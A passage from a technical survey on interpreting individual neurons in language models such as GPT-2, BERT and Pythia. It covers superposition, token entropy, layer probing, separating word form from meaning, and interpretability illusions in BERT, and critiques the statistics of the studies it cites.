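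Even so, a few of these neurons together could identify a term. Gurnee and colleagues summed the activations of three neurons from one layer, and the total separated "social security" from nearly everything else. Suppose each of three neurons has an activation of 2 on "social security" and 3 on various other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. Each neuron's activation is lower on "social security" than on those other phrases, but the sum is 6 on "social security" and at most 3 elsewhere.

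In the middle layers, they found neurons that seem to respond to a single broad property of the context. One neuron in layer 6 of Pythia-1B activates on "return" in Go code, but not in other programming languages. Others respond to French text or to documents from the US patent office. The researchers can't rule out other, very rare triggers.

The Pythia results on early layers are compatible with those on OPT, where some early neurons were dedicated to one word. There are far fewer single tokens than multi-word phrases, so some common words could have their own neurons while phrases still have to share neurons. Strict token detectors are also a small minority in the OPT counts, so many other neurons in the same layers could be polysemantic.

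For every neuron, Gurnee and colleagues also multiplied the length of the input weight vector by the bias. In theory, neurons in superposition should have large input weights and large negative biases, and the first quarter of the layers stood out in this way. But the universal neurons in GPT-2 also tend to have large negative biases, and many of them seem to respond to only one thing. The measure can't distinguish the two cases unless we also look at what activates the neurons.

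A probe with k = 1 uses only the best neuron, so comparing results across layers shows which layers contain at least one good neuron for a property, but not how common such neurons are. When F1 is high only at larger k, the reason may be something other than superposition. For example, the researchers found separate neurons for different sports, and a probe for "athlete" could combine these even if none were polysemantic.

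A neuron's score also depends on the text used for testing. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of research papers, yet less than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to lower the score much.

### Token entropy

Counts and probes both depend on a choice of threshold or property. Entropy avoids this by measuring how widely a neuron's activation is spread over the vocabulary. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, define token entropy in three steps:

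μ_d = (1/N) · Σ (activations on occurrences of token type d)

p_d = μ_d / Σ μ

H = −Σ p_d · log p_d

N is the number of tokens in the whole corpus, and the last two sums run over all token types. H is zero if all the activation falls on one type, and log V if it is spread equally over a vocabulary of V types.

The formula for μ_d divides the neuron's summed activation on a token by the size of the corpus, not by the number of times the token occurs. This makes μ_d proportional to the summed activation, so frequent tokens get more weight, although Takahashi and colleagues call it the neuron's mean response to the token.

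The effect can be large. In a corpus where " the" makes up 99% of the tokens and " bank" the other 1%, a neuron that is equally active on both has shares of 0.99 and 0.01 and an entropy of 0.06, so it looks highly selective. A neuron that is 99 times as active on " bank" as on " the" has shares of 0.5 and 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69, the highest possible for two types, so it looks completely unselective. Using the true mean per occurrence, with a minimum count for rare types, would fix this.

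The formula also assumes that no μ_d is negative. Three token types with values of 3, −1 and −1 would have shares of 3, −1 and −1, and a negative share has no real logarithm. GELU can produce activations as low as −0.17. An average of −0.1 over 50,000 occurrences of " the" adds up to −5,000, which could easily outweigh all of a neuron's strong activations. Setting negative values to zero before summing is a simple solution for GPT-2's MLP neurons, whose strong activations are all positive. It is less suitable for hidden-state coordinates, which can be strongly negative.

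Takahashi and colleagues applied their measure to hidden-state coordinates in 24-layer models they had trained. In the ordinary models, average entropy was about 9.3 to 9.5 in the first layers, fell sharply between layers 5 and 7, and rose again to between 8 and 9 near the output. If early layers were the ones most devoted to particular words, we would expect their entropy to be the lowest. But the result is hard to interpret because of the frequency weighting, and it may not hold for MLP neurons.

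They also plotted the standard deviation, which was especially large in layers 8 to 15. A large standard deviation could come from a few highly selective coordinates or from moderate variation among all of them, which is a reason to look at the full distribution.

### Probing a whole layer

Much of the evidence about BERT's layers comes from probes that use a layer's entire output vector. *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, 2025) describes two influential examples from 2019. Tenney, Das and Pavlick found that probes could detect parts of speech in BERT's early layers, syntax in the middle layers, and aspects of meaning in the later ones. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah reported a similar order, with surface features of words first, then sentence structure, then meaning and long-distance relations.

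These results describe what a layer's vector contains, and they can hold even if no individual coordinate or neuron represents the property. Suppose s is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, and n is unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 10. One coordinate equals s + n and another equals s − n. Guessing a noun's number from the sign of either coordinate would be right only 54% of the time, and a list of either coordinate's top tokens would look almost random. But the two coordinates add up to 2s, so a linear probe that uses both is always right.

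Durrani and colleagues found with probes that such information is often spread over many coordinates in BERT. So we cannot conclude from a successful probe on layer 9 that the layer has neurons for the property.

If one neuron reliably signals a property, a linear probe on its layer's MLP activations can detect the property by giving that neuron a large weight and the others zero. If a probe with enough training data fails, that is therefore evidence against such a neuron in the layer. This inference is safer than concluding from a successful probe that such a neuron exists.

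Some layer measures do not use separate coordinates. Ghosh, Datta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation*, ranked the tokens in a sentence by the length of their vectors in layer 8 of BERT-base. Rotating all the vectors together would change their coordinates but not their lengths, so the ranking contains no information about individual neurons.

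Ghosh and colleagues conclude that layer 8 gives most weight to meaningful words, but their examples are weak evidence. In "Who is the prime minister of Canada?", "prime" had a length of 22.0 and "who" had 21.0, and in a similar question about France the question mark ranked second. The paper also gives two different sets of layer 8 values for the Canada sentence.

### A selective minority

A layer average can also hide a small group of neurons that behave differently from the rest. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, provide the best evidence of such a group in language models. They looked for pairs of neurons in two separately trained models that were each other's closest match, measured by the correlation of their activations on about 10 million tokens, and called these Rosetta neurons. Their method is related to the search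 for universal neurons in GPT-2, but they also compared models from different families, including GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Qwen2.5.

The number of shared neurons grew with model size, but more slowly than the total. To check that differences in training did not cause this, Dravid and colleagues compared pairs of Pythia models with different random starting points that were trained on the same amount of text.

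| Pythia model | MLP neurons | Shared neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

This supports the earlier suggestion that larger models have a smaller share of universal neurons, which the comparison between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium had left uncertain. In untrained models of the same sizes, the method found only 51 to 143 matches.

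Dravid and colleagues then measured how selective the neurons were, using excess kurtosis:

excess kurtosis = average of ((z − z̄) / σ)⁴ − 3

Here z̄ and σ are the average and standard deviation of z. The result is zero if the values follow a normal distribution and high if a few of them are far from the average. For a neuron that has the same nonzero value on 1% of tokens and zero on the rest, the result is about 95.

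Their main measure compares a neuron's output vector with every token in the vocabulary and applies this formula to the results. They also applied the formula to the values that go into the activation function, which are closer to what a list of top tokens describes. On both measures, the average for shared neurons rose with model size, while the average for other neurons stayed near zero.

An overall average could hide this trend. Suppose the average kurtosis of shared neurons tripled from 6 to 18 between the smallest and largest models in the table, while all other neurons stayed at zero. The average over all neurons would barely change, going from 1.0 to 0.9, because the fraction of neurons that are shared fell at the same time.

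The same caution applies to the neurons that were not shared. Their average can be near zero even if a few hundred of them are highly selective, because there are tens of thousands of others. Some selective neurons probably ended up in this group because of the matching rule. If a model has two near-identical neurons, at most one of them can be the mutual best match of a given neuron in the other model.

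The distribution of shared neurons across layers differed between model sizes. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, they were concentrated in the early layers.

### Early and late layers

The probes of BERT and the neurons that Geva and colleagues sampled both support the popular rule that early layers deal with words and late layers with meaning. The rule describes averages, and some individual neurons are clear exceptions. For example, the first layer of GPT-2 small already has neurons that respond to the type of text, such as text with British spelling. Two recent studies test the rule in other ways.

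Hatua studied how GPT-2 small processes sentiment using activation patching, which means running the model on two sentences that differ in some way, copying one layer's activations from the first run into the second, and measuring how much the output changes. The output here was a positive or negative label from a probe on the last layer. Unlike the BERT probes, patching tests whether a layer's information affects the output.

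Replacing a negative word with a positive one had the largest effect in layers 0 to 3. The effect was also more consistent across contexts in these layers, with an average variability of 0.04, compared with 0.36 in later layers. Both findings agree with the first half of the rule.

A second test used 8,000 pairs of sentences involving changes such as negation, sarcasm and a new subject matter. Each type of change had its largest effect either in layers 0 to 3 or in the last layer, although Hatua had expected layers 4 to 8 to matter most. Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%. On the whole, this fits the idea that GPT-2 takes context into account late, but not the idea of a separate middle stage.

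The details are less reliable. The paper lists 14 types of change in one place and 15 in another, and puts one type in both the early and the late group. It reports that layers 9 to 11 were the three most important for 13 types, but it also says that about half of the types peaked in layers 0 to 2. The second test also included simple swaps of positive and negative words, which had their largest effect in layer 11, whereas similar swaps peaked in layer 0 in the first test. The layer where an effect peaks clearly depends on how the experiment measures it. Changes in late layers may also have larger effects because the probe reads the last layer, which leaves few or no later layers to weaken or correct them.

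Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, asked which layer matters most for each individual prediction. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and considered only layers 3 to 11, the middle half of the model. For each token, they estimated how much the prediction depended on each layer's vector h:

score of layer l = ∇_l · h_l

The gradient ∇_l measures how the log-probability of the next token responds to small changes in h_l. The researchers selected the layer with the highest score and trained one sparse autoencoder on the selected vectors. GPT-4o then sorted 100 of its features into four types. The table shows which layers the features' top-activating tokens came from.

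| Type of feature | Layers 3–5 | Layers 6–8 | Layers 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word or word family | 55.1% | 10.1% | 34.8% |
| One concept across different words | 74.7% | 1.5% | 23.8% |
| Role in context, such as comparison | 75.7% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| Punctuation, numbers, fragments or noise | 25.5% | 34.4% | 40.1% |

Concepts and contextual patterns came mostly from the shallowest layers, and simple token-level patterns came more often from the deepest, which is almost the opposite of the popular rule. Zeng and colleagues do not regard this as a refutation. The rule describes what each layer represents on average, while their scores measure which layer's vector a particular prediction is most sensitive to. A layer could represent a concept clearly at a token where the next word does not depend on that concept.

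The percentages also rest on few independent cases. Of the 100 features, 87 had all their selected vectors in a single layer, so dozens of tokens for one feature amount to little more than one observation. The percentages for the contextual type are probably the least certain. In a check on 100 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o classified only 6% as contextual. If the features in the table had a similar mix, two or three of them could change the contextual percentages completely.

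Features of the same type could also come from opposite ends of the range of layers. All 43 examples of one feature for "act", "acting" and "acted" came from layer 3, while all 64 examples of one for "free" came from layer 11.

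## Separating word form from meaning

Suppose the passages that most activate a neuron all contain the word "bank", with some about lenders and others about rivers. The neuron may respond only to the word itself, as GPT-2's unigram neurons do, or it may be polysemantic and respond to two unrelated concepts. The list of top tokens fits both explanations equally well, but if we sort the passages by meaning, we might call the neuron polysemantic in either case.

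Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) measured how much of the similarity between a layer's activations on two words comes from a shared word form, and how much from a shared meaning. They tested nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, including GPT-2 small and BERT-base. They conclude that much of what researchers have measured as polysemanticity reflects word identity, not superposition. Their comparison of whole layers is fairly sound, but their evidence about individual neurons is weaker.

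### Word vectors before 2026

Earlier studies had found that a model's vectors group by word. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the hidden-state vectors of the same word in different sentences. In BERT-base and GPT-2, the vectors for two occurrences of one word were more similar than those for two different words, though the difference shrank in the upper layers. Almost any two words in GPT-2's last layer have a cosine similarity close to 1, so Ethayarajh subtracted the average similarity of random words in the same layer.

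A word's vectors vary only partly because the word has different senses. Some of the least consistent vectors belonged to "the", "of" and "to", which aren't especially ambiguous but appear in many kinds of sentence.

Vectors can group by word and still separate the word's senses. Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019), in *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, identified a word's sense by finding the most similar vector among labelled occurrences of the same word. With the larger BERT model, this scored 76.1 out of 100 on one standard test, against 54.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense. Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, found that three example sentences per sense were enough for BERT to distinguish broad senses of nouns. So a layer may contain enough information to tell two uses of "bank" apart even if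 their vectors resemble each other more than either resembles a synonym's.

### The two-by-two design

Ait Hou and Hwa took their sentences from SemCor, a collection of American texts from the 1960s. Human annotators labelled its words with senses from WordNet, a dictionary database. The researchers picked two clearly different senses for each of 407 words (156 nouns and 251 verbs). They left out 31 very common verbs, such as "be" and "get", because WordNet's senses for these mostly reflect grammar. Each sense had 5 to 15 sentences, with an average of 10.3.

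They then compared pairs of occurrences that shared the word, the meaning, both or neither.

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | financial "bank" in two sentences | financial "bank" and river "bank" |
| **Different word** | "bank" and a synonym | "bank" and an unrelated word |

For each pair, they calculated the cosine similarity between the activations of all the MLP neurons in a layer. They had about 40,700 pairs of each kind except synonyms. Only 251 of the words had a WordNet synonym that occurred often enough in SemCor, which left about 12,500 synonym pairs.

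In all nine models, two senses of one word produced more similar activations than two synonyms did. The comparison probably overstates the effect of form a little, because synonyms rarely match exactly in meaning or use, and any mismatch also makes their activations less alike.

### What R_lex measures

Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the four averages in one number, the lexical contribution ratio. Write M for the average similarity of each kind of pair:

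R_lex = [M(word only) − M(meaning only)] / [M(both) − M(neither)]

Suppose that unrelated pairs have a similarity of B, that sharing a word adds L, and that sharing a meaning adds S. The four averages are then B, B + L, B + S and B + L + S. B cancels out, which leaves

R_lex = (L − S) / (L + S)

The share of the added similarity that comes from form is L / (L + S), which equals (1 + R_lex) / 2. For example, if the averages are 0.3 for neither, 0.4 for meaning only, 0.7 for word only and 0.8 for both, then L is 0.4 and S is 0.1, so R_lex is 0.6 and form accounts for 80% of the added similarity. An R_lex of 1 means only form matters, and −1 means only meaning does. At zero, form and meaning contribute equally, so form still accounts for half.

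The two effects may not simply add up. For example, sharing a meaning might matter more when the word is also the same. The formula still holds exactly if L is the effect of sharing a word, averaged over pairs with the same meaning and pairs with different meanings, and S is the effect of sharing a meaning, averaged over pairs with the same word and pairs with different words.

An average can hide the difference between separating a word's senses and grouping words by meaning. A layer does only the first if two uses of "bank" in the same sense are more alike than uses in different senses, but synonyms are no more alike than unrelated words. In a test on Wikipedia sentences, Ait Hou and Hwa found a few late layers in which synonyms were barely more similar than unrelated words.

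The algebra also reveals a mistake in one of Ait Hou and Hwa's checks. To test whether the 251 words with synonyms are typical, they compared M(both) − M(word only) between words with and without synonyms, and found no significant difference. They describe this gap as the core lexical confound, but both kinds of pair share a word, so the gap measures S. The check therefore shows that the words with synonyms are typical in how much meaning matters, but it doesn't test whether they are typical in how much form matters. The gap was also larger for nouns than for verbs, which they attribute to stronger effects of word identity in nouns, but it points to stronger effects of meaning.

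### GPT-2 and BERT layer by layer

The table shows R_lex in selected layers, counting from 0, with the share due to form in brackets.

| Layer | GPT-2 small | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 (87%) | 0.66 (83%) |
| 3 | 0.49 (75%) | 0.47 (74%) |
| 6 | 0.42 (71%) | 0.37 (68%) |
| 8 | 0.45 (72%) | 0.28 (64%) |
| 9 | 0.46 (73%) | 0.23 (61%) |
| 10 | 0.40 (70%) | 0.36 (68%) |
| 11 | 0.29 (65%) | 0.21 (60%) |

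Form contributes more than meaning in every layer of both models. BERT's R_lex falls faster up to layer 9, where it is half of GPT-2's. Over all twelve layers, though, R_lex falls by about 0.45 in both models, so the difference is mostly in layers 7 to 9.

Part of this difference probably arises because BERT can use the words after "bank" and GPT-2 cannot. When those words settle the sense, S is lower and R_lex is higher in GPT-2. Repeating the comparison with only sentences where the clue comes before "bank" would show how much of the difference remains.

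The share due to form doesn't fall steadily either, despite the broad trend from shallow to semantic patterns. It rises in GPT-2 between layers 7 and 9 and jumps in BERT at layer 10. In ELECTRA, which like BERT uses context from both sides, it rises from 0.25 in layer 6 to 0.54 in layer 11, although Ait Hou and Hwa describe R_lex as decreasing with depth in all models. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found a similar irregularity in newer models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, where linear probes identified the current token worst in the middle layers and somewhat better again later.

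### How far to trust cosine similarity

A few hidden-state coordinates with very large values can dominate cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a single coordinate in layer 11 of BERT accounted for 88% of the average similarity between random tokens. Similarities computed without it explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones. Rescaling every coordinate to the same mean and variance largely fixed the problem.

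They didn't test MLP neurons, but the same thing could happen there. R_lex is partly protected, because a neuron with the same large activation on every token would raise all four averages and mostly cancel out. A neuron whose activation varies with something else, such as position in the sentence, would cancel out less completely.

Ait Hou and Hwa also measured the overlap between the sets of active neurons, which gives every neuron equal weight, and the four kinds of pair came out in the same order. This makes it less likely that a few neurons with large activations produced the ordering. They counted a neuron as active if its absolute activation was above the median for the sentence, so half of a layer's neurons always count as active, including some with activations close to zero. The overlap therefore describes broad patterns of activity, whereas a list of top tokens shows only the strongest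 activations.

Cosine similarity can also understate how much a layer encodes about meaning. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared GPT-2 small's residual-stream vectors for the same word in two senses. The average cosine distance rose from 0.07 in the early layers to 0.22 in the middle, then fell to 0.17 in the late ones, but the next-word predictions read from those vectors kept diverging until the end.

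Scott and colleagues then copied the vector for one sense of a word into a sentence that used the other sense. In the late layers, about 97% of the model's top ten predictions matched those for the copied sense. This is almost guaranteed, since few layers remain that could change the vector. In the middle layers, almost 80% matched, which is better evidence that the vectors carry the sense.

The ordering also held on more recent text. Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the experiment with CoarseWSD-20, a set of Wikipedia sentences for 20 ambiguous nouns that Loureiro and colleagues had compiled. GPT-2's R_lex fell from 0.98 to 0.57. This corresponds to a fall from 99% to 79%, compared with 87% to 65% on SemCor, though Ait Hou and Hwa call the two results a close match. The percentages may be higher on CoarseWSD-20 because Loureiro and colleagues put all the text in lower case, which makes the occurrences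 of a word more uniform. The direction of the change seems to generalise better than the percentages.

### Inherited from the embeddings?

Two occurrences of a token start with the same token embedding, so some effect of form is inevitable. To test whether the model adds to this effect, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated R_lex directly from the token embeddings and compared it with R_lex for the first layer of MLP neurons.

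| Model | Embeddings | First layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.713 | 0.735 |
| BERT-base | 0.778 | 0.662 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.727 | 0.686 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.821 | 0.836 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.815 | 0.911 |

They conclude that models with one-sided context amplify the effect beyond simple reuse of the token. The evidence for GPT-2 is thin. The difference of 0.022 raises the share due to form by about one percentage point, to 87%, and in the next layer R_lex drops to 0.63, well below the embedding value. LLaMA-2-13B shows a clearer increase.

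The embedding value also has a different meaning from the others. Embeddings contain no information about the sentence, so if we ignore variants such as "bank" and "banks", any two uses of a word have a similarity of exactly 1. The formula then becomes

R_lex = [1 − M(meaning only)] / [1 − M(neither)]

If unrelated words have a similarity of 0.20 and synonyms 0.43, R_lex is 0.57 / 0.80, or about 0.71. It is below 1 only because synonyms have similar embeddings, and the model has not separated any senses. A small rise in R_lex in the first layer could mean only that synonyms have become less similar, with no stronger response to the word itself.

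A first layer with random weights would be a useful comparison, because the MLP's larger size and GELU function can change cosine similarities even without training. On present evidence, GPT-2 seems to inherit most of the effect and then reduce it.

### Sense-selective and sense-blind neurons

Ait Hou and Hwa also classified individual neurons, using a sense selectivity index for each word:

SSI = |average on sense A − average on sense B| / s

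Here s is the standard deviation of the activation within each sense, pooled over the two senses. The index is known as Cohen's d. A neuron counts as sense-selective for a word if its index is above 2 and sense-blind if it is below 0.5. In every layer of GPT-2 and BERT, fewer than 1% of neurons were sense-selective. In GPT-2 small the share ranged from 0.72% to 0.88%, which is 22 to 27 of the 3,072 neurons in a layer.

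Some neurons will pass this test by chance. The table shows how many we would expect in a layer if activations were normally distributed and unrelated to the word's sense.

| Sentences per sense | Chance of an index above 2 | Expected neurons out of 3,072 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 41 |
| 8 | 0.13% | 4 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 1 |

With five sentences per sense, chance alone would produce more selective neurons than Ait Hou and Hwa found. With about ten, their average, it would produce only one, so most of the 22 to 27 they found are probably not due to chance. Words with few sentences still contribute a disproportionate number of chance neurons. If a fifth of the words had only five sentences per sense, they would add about eight such neurons to the average. Shuffling the sense labels and recounting would give a reliable estimate of the number expected by chance for each word, without assuming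 a normal distribution.

The sentences for each sense may also differ in topic or style. SemCor's sentences come from longer texts, and a text about rivers will probably use "bank" in the same sense throughout. If most of the sentences for one sense come from a single text, a neuron that responds to that text's topic or style will look sense-selective. Shuffling the labels of individual sentences wouldn't reveal this, so a careful test would use sentences from several texts for each sense.

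### Probes and their selection

Probes on the sense-selective neurons identified the sense with more than 90% accuracy, while probes on the sense-blind neurons were near chance. The high accuracy follows almost directly from the definition of sense-selective neurons. If a neuron's averages on two senses are two standard deviations apart, we can guess the sense from that neuron alone with 84% accuracy. Four such neurons that vary independently would raise this to 98%.

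Even neurons that qualified by chance would reach an accuracy above 90% on the sentences used to select them. Cross-validation, which trains a probe on some sentences and tests it on the rest, prevents this inflation only if the researchers reselect the neurons for each split, using only the training sentences. Ait Hou and Hwa's formal definition of the index doesn't include this step. Without it, the accuracy would mostly reflect how they chose the neurons.

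The result for sense-blind neurons is just as hard to interpret. In one test they scored 41.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two senses. One possible cause is leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on all the sentences except one and tests on that one. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that this method lowers measured performance. With ten sentences per sense, removing one from sense A leaves nine for A and ten for B, so a probe with no useful information will tend to choose B and be wrong.

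Selecting neurons because their average activations don't differ between senses has a similar effect. Suppose a neuron averages exactly 0 on both senses, with ten sentences each, and has an activation of 0.9 on one sentence of sense A. When that sentence is held out, the average for sense A becomes −0.1. The activation of 0.9 is now closer to the average for sense B, so a probe that picks the nearest average misclassifies the sentence. The same happens for every sentence with a nonzero activation.

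A neuron may also count as sense-blind because the sample was too small. If a neuron's true index is 1, its measured index will fall below 0.5 about 13% of the time with ten sentences per sense, and about 20% with five. Weak differences can also be informative when combined. A hundred independent neurons with a true index of 0.3 are all sense-blind by the definition, yet an ideal probe that combined them would be right 93% of the time. A real probe trained on about twenty sentences could easily fail to find the right weights. "Sense-blind" should therefore mean only that a neuron showed no large difference in the test, since it may still carry information about meaning.

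### Switching the neurons off

The ablation results are better evidence, because Ait Hou and Hwa measured the effect on held-out sentences. Before ablation, GPT-2 favoured words that fit the sense, such as "loan" for a financial bank and "shore" for a river bank, 73% of the time. Ablating sense-selective neurons lowered this accuracy by 8 percentage points, compared with less than one point for sense-blind neurons.

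Their conclusion that the sense-selective neurons are causally necessary for telling senses apart is too strong. Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-2 kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The neurons help, but the model can often tell senses apart without them.

Ablation had a small effect on overall prediction, changing perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by less than 3 points. Ait Hou and Hwa attribute this to ablating only about 150 neurons. Since a GPT-2 layer has at most 27 sense-selective neurons for an average word, those 150 must have come from several layers or words, or included some below the cutoff. In a separate test on ten words in layer 6, the effect of ablating selective neurons was 5 to 72 times more specific to one sense than the effect of ablating blind neurons.

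### Removing word form from a layer

Ait Hou and Hwa also tried to remove the effect of form from a whole layer. They found the directions in activation space along which different words differ most, called these the lexical identity subspace, and removed the strongest ones. The table gives averages over GPT-2's layers.

| Directions removed | M(word only) − M(meaning only) | R_lex |
|---|---|---|
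| 0 | 0.119 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.087 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.047 | 0.41 |
| 50 | −0.028 | below 0 |

Twenty directions are less than 1% of the 3,072 dimensions, so the effect of form is fairly concentrated. But each direction is a weighted mixture of neurons, so the result doesn't mean that twenty neurons encode word form. The starting value of 0.65 is also well above 0.48, the average of the values reported for GPT-2's individual layers, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

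Their explanation of how the gap closes is backwards. They report that two senses of a word became slightly more similar and synonyms less similar, which would widen the gap. The figures add up only if the signs are reversed, and even then the row for ten directions has a small discrepancy. The reversed signs also make more sense, since removing word form should make two senses of "bank" less alike and synonyms more alike.

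They report that filtering out word form improves word sense disambiguation. Any such improvement should be compared with a baseline that always chooses the most common sense, because some words are used almost entirely in one sense. In the CoarseWSD-20 test sentences, that baseline would be right for 95% of the uses of "bank" and 99.5% of the uses of "pitcher".

### A feature active for 232 words

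Sparse autoencoders do not get rid of sense-blind units. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18% to 36% of the active features blended a word's senses, and quadrupling the number of features in the dictionary made little difference. One feature was sense-blind for 232 of the 407 words.

This example is poor evidence for an effect of word form. A feature that represents a word's form should be active on that word and little else, but this one is active on more than half of the words in the study, so it more likely represents something they have in common. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features active on more than a tenth of all tokens, mainly in the model Gemma 2 2B. In the early layers, many of these features distinguished nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the". All 407 of Ait Hou and Hwa's words are nouns or verbs,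 so a feature like that would be sense-blind for most of them.

The same problem arises with MLP neurons. A neuron labeled "sense-blind" may respond to one word, to a part of speech, or to almost any text, and comparing two senses of one word cannot distinguish these cases. R_lex partly corrects for this by subtracting the similarity of unrelated words, but the "sense-blind" label includes no such correction.

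### Testing a single neuron

The two-by-two design can be adapted to a single neuron whose top tokens are all "bank". The table shows which words would activate it strongly under four explanations.

| What the neuron responds to | "bank" (money) | "bank" (river) | "lender" | "riverside" | "chair" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "bank" | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Finance | yes | no | yes | no | no |
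| Two concepts, finance and riverbanks | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Nouns in general | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Each column needs many sentences on varied subjects, and in GPT-2 the words that show which sense is meant have to come before "bank". A neuron that is inactive on "lender" might still respond to "creditor" or "building society", so several synonyms should fail to activate it before we conclude that it responds only to the word "bank".

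## Testing a reading on other corpora and against random directions

A reading can pass every test on one collection of text and fail on another. If a corpus of financial news never mentions riverbanks, ranking its tokens can't show how the neuron responds to them. A simple check is to repeat the ranking on a different kind of text. Another is to rank the same text by a random direction, an arbitrary weighted mixture of a layer's numbers, and read its top examples in the same way. If readers find patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, finding a pattern for a neuron is weak evidence that the neuron is a special unit.

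*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) is the standard reference for both checks. In it, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran BERT-base on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they kept the last layer's vector at the classification token that starts every sequence. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of this hidden-state vector.

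Coordinate 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each corpus. Its top Quora questions asked what a song was about, including songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering passages, its top sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

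### Patterns in random directions

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had people read sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a randomly chosen coordinate, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. The readers knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranking or random. Two people read each set. To count, a pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

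| Ten sentences from | Sets | Both readers found a pattern | 95% interval | Readers disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the top of a coordinate | 25 | 20 (80%) | 59–93% | 2 |
| the top of a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 65–93% | 6 |
| a random draw | 29 | 4 (14%) | 4–32% | 11 |

Top-ranking sentences clearly have more in common than random ones. With so few sets, the comparison between coordinates and random directions is much less precise, and the true rate for either could be about 20 percentage points higher than for the other. Reliably detecting a difference between 80% and 60% would take about 80 sets of each kind.

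The disagreements show the risk of reading lists alone. Counted separately, readers found a pattern in 19 of 58 readings of random sentences (33%), so a researcher without a second reader could expect to find a pattern in about a third of random lists.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate across the four corpora. If each corpus gave one pattern 80% of the time and no pattern ever recurred, the average would be 3.2, so some patterns may have carried over. But two of the corpora come from Wikipedia, and lists from two unrelated coordinates would sometimes match as well. The 2.5 figure therefore also needs a baseline for chance agreement, which could come from counting the distinct patterns in four lists from four different coordinates. The sample is also small. The 25 sets are split 5, 8, 6 and 6 between the corpora, so unless the researchers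 annotated further sets, they could have read only a few coordinates on all four.

### Why the patterns changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. The first is that the corpora occupy separate regions of the model's vector space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector with high accuracy. The Quora question and the line of fiction that lie furthest along a direction are therefore in different regions, and may have nothing in common except lying far along that direction.

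They also compared the range of values in each coordinate's top ten sentences between pairs of corpora. The ranges overlapped in 38% of cases, and in the other 62%, every top sentence from one corpus had a higher value than every top sentence from the other. In those cases the two lists differ in activation level as well as in kind of text, so a pattern in the lower list is weaker evidence against a reading based on the higher one. A comparison between corpora should therefore always include the activations beside the examples.

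The second cause is that sentences with similar vectors tend to be about similar things. The ten sentences at the far end of a direction may be neighbours, in which case they will share a subject even if that subject does not become more common along the direction. To test this, the researchers measured how similar the top sentences were to each other and to their nearest neighbours, and scored the overlap between the two distributions from 0 to 1. The average was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without, and the difference was statistically significant. They conclude that the patterns come mainly from neighbouring sentences, but "mainly" seems too strong. The difference suggests that neighbours contribute, but an overlap of 0.026 is close to none.

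A few odd sentences can also fill many lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 coordinates, and the 1% of questions furthest from the rest took up 48% of all top-ten places. Several coordinates had nested quotation marks as their pattern, and the song questions for coordinate 221 contain them too, so the pattern for 221 may have more to do with Quora's outliers than with the coordinate. The patterns still changed between corpora after the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences, so outliers were not the whole explanation. But it is still worth counting how many other neurons have the same passage in their lists.

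The third cause is the reader. The six annotators differed widely in how readily they saw patterns, from 0.56 per set to 1.6.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

If a list can look coherent for these reasons, we need another way to tell whether a direction represents something. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept. A global concept becomes more common as we move along a direction, wherever we start. A dataset-level concept does so only in the region that one corpus occupies. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept becomes more common. For example, if mathematics were a local concept, the neighbours of one equation would be other equations, but sentences would not become steadily more mathematical along any direction.

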